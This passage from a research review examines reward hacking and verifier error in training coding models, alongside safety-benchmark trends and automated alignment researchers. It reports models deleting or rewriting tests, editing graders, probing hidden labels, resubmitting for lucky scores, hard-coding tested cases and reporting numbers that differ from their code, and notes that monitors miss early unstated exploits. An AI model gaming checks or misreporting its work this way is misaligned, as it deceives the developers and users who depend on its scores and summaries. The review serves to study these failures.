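Each test probably had few goals. The computer-use percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, so Mythos Preview's 21.4% looks like three goals out of 14. With less reasoning, its coding figure was 2.5%, apparently one goal out of 40, while Opus 4.6 stayed at zero. The browser result favors Mythos Preview because the professionals had developed their attacks against Opus 4.6, and Anthropic notes that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to the new model.

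Something other than checkability must explain most of coding's lead, because in any of these settings a program can usually tell whether an attack succeeded by looking for the action the attacker wanted. For example, an agent that browses the web or handles email probably meets more text from strangers. The change in the computer-use row is better evidence that checkable work makes safety easier to improve. Anthropic had a repeatable attack score for a serious weakness, and within two months its newest model did much better on it. But Mythos Preview was also a far more capable model, so the gain may not have come from work on the score.

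Dishonest summaries are a third concern, because users often read a coding agent's summary instead of its code. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic gave three models six scores on more than 100 coding tasks. One score was for honesty, meaning whether the model's claims rested on what its tools had returned. All three models, including Sonnet 4.6, came close to the maximum. With scores this high, the test may be too easy, and it can't show whether the next model is an improvement.

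Some dishonest summaries are easy to check, at least once someone knows what to compare. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark of coding environments that tempt models to cheat, run on Fable 5.2 just after its release in November. The model cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best. Its accounts of its work sounded so honest that peralice first suspected the grader of false positives, but the model had reported numbers that differed from those in its code. The work took only a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

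The cards from later in the year don't show progress with every release. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety tests. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for prompt injection.

The tests also change, so scores from different cards aren't always comparable. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic made its test of malicious coding requests harder by adding cases such as requests to write ransomware, and older models scored worse than they had in their own cards. Comparisons within one card are more reliable. On the harder test, Mythos Preview refused 96.7% of malicious requests and Opus 4.6 refused 83.3%, while both completed about 93% of the legitimate ones.

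All these scores measure how often a model misbehaves, which is only part of the risk. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview took reckless actions less often than earlier models, but that those actions tended to have worse consequences because it was more capable. Overall risk can therefore rise while the scores improve. Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "very low" in June, but raised its rating to "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with the higher rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

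### Agents that improve an alignment score

When safety work has a number to improve, AI agents can do some of the improving. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried this on a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small model, the weak teacher, labels examples and gets many of them wrong. A larger model, the strong student, has to learn as much as possible from those labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

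> PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is what the student achieves after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher.

The teacher in this experiment had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which reply in a chat people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own sandbox and a vague starting direction. They shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about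 $18,000.

Wen and colleagues describe most of the methods as simple and intuitive, and a few as "alien", meaning that people would not have considered them. One alien method trains the student on only half of the examples, chosen mainly because the teacher's labels agree with how the student already groups similar examples. It reached a PGR of 0.75. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

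The comparison with people favors the agents, since they worked far more hours and could ask for a score as often as they liked. With unlimited scoring, the agents were also choosing methods by their results on the test set, so 0.97 is probably too high. Results on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging code. When Wen and colleagues tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

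The agents also gamed the metric. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to pick that, ignoring the teacher. Agents worked out some of the hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. They also tried many random seeds and kept the lucky ones. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Although this is a sensible way to check code, it bypassed the weak teacher the agents were supposed to learn from, so the ease of checking made the score easier to cheat.

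Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten in hundreds of hours. The researchers disqualified the hacks they found, and finding them required people to inspect the methods as well as the scores.

A follow-up built more protection into the score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small open-weight models to reduce ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once. Each benchmark's score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the new training closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these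 shares, so an agent couldn't make up for no progress on one benchmark by doing well on the others. If an agent closed 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

The agents never saw the test questions. A separate program rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability, and a monitor read each method's code before training. One more benchmark for each failure stayed hidden throughout.

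The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the distance. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then had another model probe the trained models in open conversations, where the trained models behaved better on almost every failure. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered a good deal.

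For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But people submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this result as a direct comparison. They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

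They also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, which is closer to the problem a company actually faces. After about 60 hours, its best solution had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the agent was directly optimizing the score from the open conversations, which the main experiment had used as the independent test.

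### A safety score is also a target

A developer who trains against a safety test changes what the test measures. After training, the agent that deleted failing tests might leave them in place and edit the expected results so that they pass. The script that looks for deletions would show a rate of zero, but users would be no better off. This is verifier error under the split used earlier.

A second, hidden benchmark catches a model or method that has only adapted to particular questions. It helps less when the same people build both benchmarks and overlook the same things. Wen and colleagues held out test data that came from different sources or was harder, but tricks that relied on quirks in the mathematics and coding data worked there too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even a hidden benchmark is only a proxy for how a model behaves in deployment.

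Real use adds situations that nobody thought to test. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen kinds of safety check. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behavior appeared only later, in monitored internal use, which produced a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. Anthropic says that its automated tests don't imitate very long sessions well and that finding rare behavior takes many sessions. Users can also notice general patterns that are missing from test scores. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as much worse in practice than their system cards led him to expect.

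Real sessions are also less likely to look like tests, which matters because some models behave better when told they are being tested.

Anthropic used these incidents to adjust the model's training, and had its automated tests continue from real sessions that had gone wrong. It also notes that these tests are biased, because a new model that behaved just as badly in different situations would look safer on them. An incident stops being independent evidence once the developer starts training against it. One way to keep the test independent is to split incidents by date. For example, the developer could train on incidents up to the end of June and test on July's sessions before using those for training too.

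This check is useful only after a large number of sessions. A developer who sees no serious incidents in 3,000 sessions can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,000, assuming the monitor misses none. At such a rate, a model that runs a million sessions a day could still cause hundreds of serious incidents daily. The check also detects failures only after they happen. That is tolerable for deleted tests, which a user can restore from the project's history, but not for failures that do lasting damage the first time they happen.

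## The case that the verifier becomes the target

Training can teach a model to cheat even if the model doesn't intend to. If some attempts earn reward without doing the task, and earn it more reliably than honest attempts do, each update makes them more common. A toy model with two strategies shows how fast this can happen and on which tasks.

### Honest work against a shortcut

Suppose an AI model does honest work in 99% of its attempts at a task, and this work passes the tests at rate s. In the other 1% it takes a shortcut that always passes but leaves the job undone. Under an exponential-weights update, each training step multiplies a strategy's weight by e^(η × average reward), where η sets the size of the step. The weight of honest work grows by a factor of e^(ηs) and that of the shortcut by e^η. The shortcut's odds against honest work therefore grow each step by a factor of

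> e^η / e^(ηs) = e^(η(1−s))

The shortcut starts at odds of 1 to 99, so it becomes the majority once those odds have grown 99-fold. With η = 1, this takes ln 99 / (1 − s) steps, or about 4.6 / (1 − s).

| | Hard task (s = 0.02) | Easy task (s = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the shortcut's odds per step | × 2.66 | × 1.05 |
| Steps until the shortcut is the majority | about 5 | about 92 |
| Pass rate at the start | 3% | 95% |
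| True success at the start | 2% | 94% |

On the hard task, the pass rate climbs from 3% to 58% in five steps, while true success falls from 2% to just under 1%. The test suite hasn't changed, but its false-positive rate has risen from 1% to 58% because most of the wrong work is now the kind it accepts.

The shortcut earns the same reward on both tasks, but it spreads faster on the hard one because honest work there rarely earns any. The toy model therefore predicts that hacking will concentrate on the hardest tasks.

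Its biggest simplification is to assume that honest work never improves. In real training, the update also favors whatever set the successful honest attempts apart from the failed ones. At the opposite extreme, training reinforces successful honest attempts as precisely as it reinforces the shortcut. Both then pass every time, and the ratio between them stays where it started. On the hard task that ratio is 2 to 1, so shortcuts end up as a third of all attempts, compared with about 1% on the easy task. Real training lies somewhere between these extremes, but the hard task ends up with a larger share of shortcuts in both.

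*Rate or Fate?* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It models training using replicator dynamics, the mathematics of natural selection, in which a type of answer spreads if it receives more reward than average. Wrong answers then die out whenever J, the measure of verifier quality introduced earlier, is positive. On the hard task above, J starts at 0.99, almost perfect, yet the shortcut survives at both extremes. The results differ because *Rate or Fate?* assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, while the shortcut is a wrong answer that always passes.

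The toy model also assumes that the AI model finds the shortcut. By its formula, a shortcut that starts at one attempt in a million needs only 14 steps to take over. In practice, the AI model has to produce the shortcut by chance first, which takes about a million attempts on average. Even a shortcut that starts at 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts. In the limiting case, as *Rate or Fate?* points out, training can't amplify a behavior whose starting probability is zero.

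Real shortcuts may also fail. A shortcut that passes at rate r spreads only while r is greater than s, so an unreliable one dies out once honest work passes more often. Many training runs penalize the model for drifting far from where it started, which slows the shortcut's spread. The toy model treats each task separately, whereas a real model may learn a shortcut on hard tasks and then use it on easy ones that it could have solved honestly.

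### Why the reward curve can't settle it

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, drop the two fixed strategies and let the model's parameters shift continuously. Let p be the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The training objective is p alone, so the split between right and wrong doesn't enter into it. True success is p(1 − q), assuming the verifier accepts all correct work. It falls while reward rises whenever

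> p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correct work lost as accepted attempts shift toward errors, and the right side is the correct work gained as the verifier accepts more. In the earlier example, the verifier accepted 70% of attempts, and 10% of those were wrong. If acceptance rises to 85%, true success falls only if more than 26% of accepted attempts are wrong.

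Two forces drive q. The first, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is that accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so training reinforces them more as they spread. The second, leakage, occurs because behaviors overlap in the model's parameters. An update that makes right answers more likely than rejected ones may also make accepted errors more likely than right answers. Leakage can also work in the opposite direction, and if it is strong enough to outweigh hack bias, the share of errors shrinks.

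Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't show whether hacking is happening. Their proof compares a world in which every accepted answer is right with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same record of prompts, attempts and rewards, and no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two worlds. The proof doesn't cover a stricter test suite, or a person who reads the code and knows what the task required, because both add information that isn't in the record.

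### When honest reward is scarce

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, came close to testing the toy model directly. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A solution earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing all the tests. The models also had permission to edit the function that ran the tests, though nobody suggested it.

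From the first training step, both models tried to rewrite the tests. For about ten steps this mostly failed, because the rewritten tests still contained checks that the models' own solutions couldn't pass. The models then mostly wrote real solutions, which also seldom passed. After about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any solution would pass, and this soon dominated training. The pattern appeared in all five random seeds for each model. Gupta and Joshi report that Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of attempts when it could, and solved 1.2% of problems when it couldn't.

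Wu and Tang then changed how much reward honest work could earn. Given easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer, did return to it. In another set of runs, they limited how many correct attempts could count toward each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, hacking became dominant sooner in both models. This fits the toy model well, since the limit cuts the reward for honest work but not for the shortcut. But Wu and Tang don't present write access to the tests as typical of real coding systems, and their hacking rates are weak evidence of how often those systems hack.

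*Kevin* (2025) reports the same problem arising by accident in models trained to write fast code for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often called the existing reference program instead of writing its own. According to *Kevin*, when a model can't yet solve a task, hacked attempts are probably the only ones that earn reward, and normalization then magnifies that reward. Under GRPO, a passing attempt in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one to pass, but only +0.38 if seven pass. The developers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, but it found a subtler shortcut, rewriting the simple operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones to the existing library.

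### What shortcuts exploit

Some shortcuts fit the code to the tests, so that it gives the right output for the tested inputs and little else, like the special case for `kernS` described earlier. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found examples in published training data. One patch made an exception for the exact path that the test checked. Another detected the random numbers the test used and looked up stored answers.

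A model can also change the tests, the grader or the problem itself. Mythos Preview, for example, deleted failing tests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks the answer in another. The puzzle was to reach a target number using each of several given numbers once. Some models overrode the check, and others changed the target to a number they could reach.

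Sometimes the environment leaks the answer. Xiaomi's containers held the official fix in the project's history, and the reference program in *Kevin* was itself a correct answer. Rajan describes a code-breaking task whose secret text came from sentences the agent could read elsewhere in its files.

When tests check too little, incomplete work passes without any trick. One rewarded patch in Rajan's audit loaded only 400 of the 589 language definitions it should have. Another dropped two security checks from a login service. In two tasks, the tests checked only unrelated changes that the project's developers had made alongside the fix, so a patch that did not address the reported bug received full reward.

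These shortcuts differ in how many tasks they work on. A model that learns to edit the grader can get reward on every task where the grader is editable, whereas a bug that happens to slip past one test suite gets it nothing on the next task. The toy model's shortcut is much more like editing the grader, which matters when we compare the training experiments.

### How often tests accept wrong work

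Rajan measured how often a determined attacker can get a wrong patch past the tests, and how often wrong patches pass when models are trying to do the task.

For the first, Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the fail-to-pass tests and the beginning of the project's fix for each. Rajan asked it for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran each patch in the task's container. A second program compared the passing patches with the project's fix on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the project's fix on any input. Claude Sonnet 5.5 later tried to hack the same tasks, both with and without seeing the project's fix.

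| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable, with the difference on a case from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without the true fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer estimate, because a patch that differs only on cases nobody mentioned may be a valid alternative. The measured rates for the same tests more than double with a stronger attacker, so they depend on the attacker as well as the tests. The sample is also narrow, covering only two of the benchmark's twelve projects. In R2E-Gym, a public set of training environments, Sonnet 4 could hack between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks.

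The audit itself needed checking. Its first version, from June 2026, gave a rate of 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but on 3 of the 14 tasks it counted, the only patches that passed were the true fix or trivial variations of it. This can happen because an attacker looking for the shortest patch that passes will sometimes fix the bug.

The second measurement concerns 5,016 attempts at bug-fixing tasks in the public dataset SWE-smith, all of which had passed their tests. Developers had already fine-tuned the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B on them. Rajan ran 873 of these attempts whose patches weren't identical to the true fix. Of the 873, 60.7% behaved differently from the true fix on some input, and 19.4% (169 attempts) did so on a case that the bug report described.

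The 19.4% is an upper bound on the share of wrong fixes. No person labeled the 169 cases, but an AI reviewer judged 60 to be wrong (a rate of 6.9%), 91 to be harmless (they printed things in a different order, for example) and 18 to be unclear. A second reviewer, a different model that didn't see those verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked another 32 as wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if we count only the fixes both reviewers called wrong, and 10.5% if we count those either did. In 15 of the harmless cases, the rewarded patch followed the bug report more closely than the "true" fix did.

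Rajan got similar results for R2E-Gym's published training attempts. Of 485 attempts, 16.7% differed from the true fix on a case from the bug report, and the first reviewer judged 5.4% wrong. In a newer NVIDIA dataset, 2.3% of 384 rewarded attempts were judged wrong, although a stricter review makes that a lower bound.

Perhaps one accepted patch in fifteen was wrong in SWE-smith, while an attacker with a strong model could beat the tests on more than half of the SWE-bench tasks. The pessimistic argument concerns the gap between these two rates. The lower rate describes attempts that a test suite filtered once. A model that trains against the same tests for hundreds of steps might move toward the higher rate, but only training experiments can show whether it does.

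Rajan also checked whether weak tests raise public scores. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench, pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap seems to arise because the attacker could hack only tasks that were possible to pass. Rajan still found a modest effect (p = 0.014) after pooling three attacks and allowing for this.

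### The same training with two verifiers

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained two copies of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the verifier. The tasks are logic puzzles. Each describes several trains, some going east and some going west, and the model has to find the rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car."

An extensional verifier checks only whether the proposed rule gives each train in the puzzle the right label. A model can satisfy it by listing the answers, such as east for train 0 and west for train 1. An isomorphic verifier renames all the trains and cars before checking the rule. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails.

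In the run with the extensional verifier, the model's scores under both verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the isomorphic score leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart, with a maximum reward of 10. In the run with the isomorphic verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the weaker verifier caused the hacking, though it comes from one kind of puzzle and a single pair of runs.

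Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to finished models. Those that hadn't gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards never submitted a list, though the researchers had to guess how developers had trained the closed models. The open model Olmo 3 32B never submitted one either, but Olmo 3.1 32B, which had the same training for longer, did so 13 times. GPT-5 mini submitted no lists at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest.

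As the toy model predicts, the shortcuts were more common on hard puzzles, with 40 across the ten easier levels and 458 across the ten harder ones. But nearly three-quarters of the 458 came from one model, GPT-5 nano. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, it solved 3% honestly and submitted shortcuts for 74%, whereas GPT-5 solved 50% and used a shortcut once. GPT-5 mini on its lowest setting solved only 8% of those puzzles and took no shortcuts, so difficulty alone isn't enough, and the model also has to come up with the shortcut.

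### Which errors do damage

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors deliberately added to a verifier affect training. The task was to add and subtract decimals, which has unambiguous right answers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English only slowed training, because one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector.

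False positives that followed a pattern did more harm. In one run, the verifier accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly." The model learned to open with that word and otherwise did fairly normal arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report that it reached 64.3% true accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. In another run, the verifier accepted any response that contained "python." To include the word, the model started writing code that it couldn't run and making up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

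Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities. One is how often the trigger appears before training. The other, conditional advantage, is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would earn from a perfect verifier. It is positive if the trigger tends to go with right answers and negative if it tends to go with wrong ones. They tried many three-token phrases as triggers and found roughly this pattern:

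| | Trigger goes with right answers | Trigger goes with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Common at the start** | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| **Rare at the start** | Trigger can spread, and accuracy levels off too low | Trigger fades and does little harm |

A trigger that earned reward only half the time didn't take over, much as the toy model would predict for an unreliable shortcut.

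The verifier's overall error rate did not predict the outcome of training well. In one comparison, a verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and accuracy leveled off. The researchers then removed half of these errors, so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side. Training went worse, probably because the reward now pushed the model steadily in one direction.

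Similar failures happen with errors that nobody planted, at least when the verifier is another language model. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Such outputs don't pass test suites, but a model can earn reward just as easily if the harness lets it edit the grader.

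### Shortcuts that come from earlier training

The toy model starts with the shortcut at 1%, and Khalifa and colleagues show one way a model could pick up a shortcut before reinforcement learning. Developers often first fine-tune a model on examples written by a stronger one. For the Countdown puzzles, Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common practice, kept every one that passed the tests. About 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes tampered with the files when it couldn't find an answer.

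Without fine-tuning on the o4-mini solutions, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning, and the other six got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned those six on the solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. Right after fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to exploit the tests, and their hacking rates later peaked at 80% to 90%. As they hacked more, they solved fewer puzzles honestly. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, and the smaller models stayed below 20%.

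A higher share of cheats could overcome some of this resistance. Llama-3.2-3B was among the models whose hacking rate stayed below 20%, but its rate reached about 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, 5% of them cheats. The original set had more cheats, roughly 190 compared with about 100, so their share seems to have mattered more than their number. When the researchers removed the cheats before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

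Fine-tuning may also determine which shortcut a model learns. Qwen2.5-7B almost always overrode the checking code, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without the o4-mini examples, always changed the target number. But the models' different sizes could also explain this.

These results suggest that a clean reinforcement learning setup isn't enough to judge the risk, because a model can learn a shortcut from data used in an earlier stage of training. Whether these habits spread to other kinds of behavior is a separate question. The puzzle is small, and the cheating in it is blatant and over in one turn. A coding agent that works for hours has many more ways both to hide a shortcut and to do the work honestly.

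### Ordinary bugs as false positives

The most awkward result for the pessimists comes from Zhang's experiment, which compared training on a real test suite, with errors nobody had planted, to training on better tests. The faulty tests inflated the training reward but made almost no difference on held-out tasks. Rajan had called for this kind of comparison in the first version of the audit.

Zhang had preregistered the analysis, fixing the main questions and criteria before seeing the results. Zhang would count the harm as small if the data ruled out a gap of 1.5 points or more. The upper confidence bound was 0.75 points, which met that criterion.

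If the model had been learning to exploit the tests, wrong programs should have made up a growing share of the rewarded ones. Between the first and last quarters of training, the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set rose from 14.5% to 15.2%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps instead of 400 and again found no growth, although for one of them the statistical test probably would not have detected a rise of four percentage points.

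The errors also seem to predate training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of the passing ones failed the larger test set. This share predicted which tasks would produce the most false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, against 2.1% on the others. On 9 of the 11 tasks with the most persistent errors, the same wrong outputs were at least as common among the untrained models' passing programs as among the trained models'.

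These errors didn't spread because the model had no single habit to learn that passed more often than genuine attempts to solve the task. When right and wrong programs in the same group both pass, they get the same reward, so the wrong ones gain an advantage only when every passing attempt in the group is a false positive. That was fairly common, happening in 12% to 14% of groups with any passing attempt. But one task's bug doesn't help on another, and even on the task with the most persistent error, all 55 wrong programs that Zhang confirmed were different.

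This suggests that thin tests alone are less dangerous than a grader the model can edit or a loophole like listing the trains. That may not hold for larger models. A more capable model might notice that tests in general check less than the task asks for and learn to do only what they are likely to check, a habit that would earn reward on many tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody had yet studied verifier errors in the training of agents that do long tasks, so the evidence about such agents comes from audits like Rajan's.

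### Runs that barely learned to hack

Researchers who set out to produce reward hacking don't always succeed. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that works on open AI models, describes one such attempt in *Investigating reward hacking*. Its researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Each problem had a verifier with the loophole, a secure verifier for comparison, and a hint that made it possible to work out the loophole.

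They trained models from the Qwen 3 family, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one example run, the gap between the weak and secure verifiers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that gap came from honest programs with bugs that the weak tests accepted, rather than from the intended kind of hacking.

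The researchers then fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new loopholes. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Qwen was evidently able to hack but had little inclination to, and EleutherAI suspects that this explains the slow learning.

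That can't be the full explanation, since Qwen3-8B hacked heavily in Countdown-Code once fine-tuning had shown it how. How often the model tries the shortcut at the start of training probably matters more. Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, so training had many attempts to reinforce. EleutherAI's loopholes were often obscure, and training can hardly reinforce a shortcut that the model almost never tries. If so, the slow runs don't contradict the toy model, but they do show how much its results depend on the assumption that the shortcut starts at 1%.

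In a follow-up, EleutherAI measured how rare such attempts can be. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on one set of loopholes and tracked how often it exploited others. They used fine-tuning because it was cheaper and more predictable than reinforcement learning. At the first checkpoint, the rate was about 3 in 10,000 attempts. They saw no exploits of four of the more complicated kinds of loophole until much later. By the last checkpoint, the overall rate was 61%.

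The early exploits of the verifier mostly looked accidental. At step 15, 62.5% of the successful ones came with reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit," "cheat" or "bypass." By step 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%. A monitor that searches for stated intentions to cheat would miss most of the early cases, when exploits are still rare.

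## Does passing the tests mean the work is good in use?

Most of the training experiments above judged a model's work by a stricter verifier, but users apply a wider standard. They want code that solves the problem they had in mind, fits the rest of the project and stays easy to change. If tests capture most of this, rising scores are good news even with some hacking. Otherwise, scores can overstate how good the work is even when no model has cheated.

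### What maintainers would merge

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into its code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, paid four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They said whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

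The AI patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, somewhat more than half of a model's attempts passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only a little over a fifth, a difference of 34.9 percentage points. If true success means that a maintainer would merge the patch as it stands, this difference is verifier error in the split used earlier.

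The maintainers are an imperfect standard too, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if 60% of a model's patches pass the tests and maintainers would merge 24%, the adjusted merge rate is about 35%, and the gap shrinks from 36 percentage points to 25. The actual adjusted gap was 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). Even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

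METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points, so disagreement over finishing touches explains only part of the result.

These errors look much larger than the ones Rajan found in SWE-smith, where reviewers judged about 6% to 11% of rewarded fixes to be wrong. The data differ, and Rajan's reviewers asked whether a fix behaved correctly, while the maintainers asked whether they wanted it in their project.

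METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, but as OpenAI points out, the tests can be too strict and fail valid patches. To see how much this mattered, METR had the maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. With such a small sample, the true rate could be above one in ten, which would narrow the gap by a few points.

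METR also recorded the most serious problem in each rejected patch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more patches that passed without properly solving the reported problem. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often, but many of the additional passing patches were badly written, so its merge rate hardly rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

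If training against tests widens the gap, merge rates should rise more slowly than test scores. They rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. METR treats the trend as weak evidence, so the study provides much stronger evidence that the gap is large than that it is growing.

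### What the tests left out

METR's earlier, smaller *Research Update* (2025) looked more closely at the flaws in patches that pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the original developers 1.3 hours each on average. The model couldn't see the developers' tests, and its attempts passed them 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read one attempt for each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

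| Problem | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle code | 50% | 64% |

Only the first row differs much between the columns. The tests were fairly good at detecting whether the code worked, but passing them gave almost no information about what the other rows measure. One column has only four patches, so each counts for 25 percentage points and the table can show only large differences.

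METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, and 42 minutes on average across all 15 patches, which implies about 48 minutes for the failing ones. Passing patches therefore needed about 22 minutes less repair than failing ones, on tasks that took people 78 minutes from scratch. The repair times are rough guesses by reviewers who hadn't written the original code.

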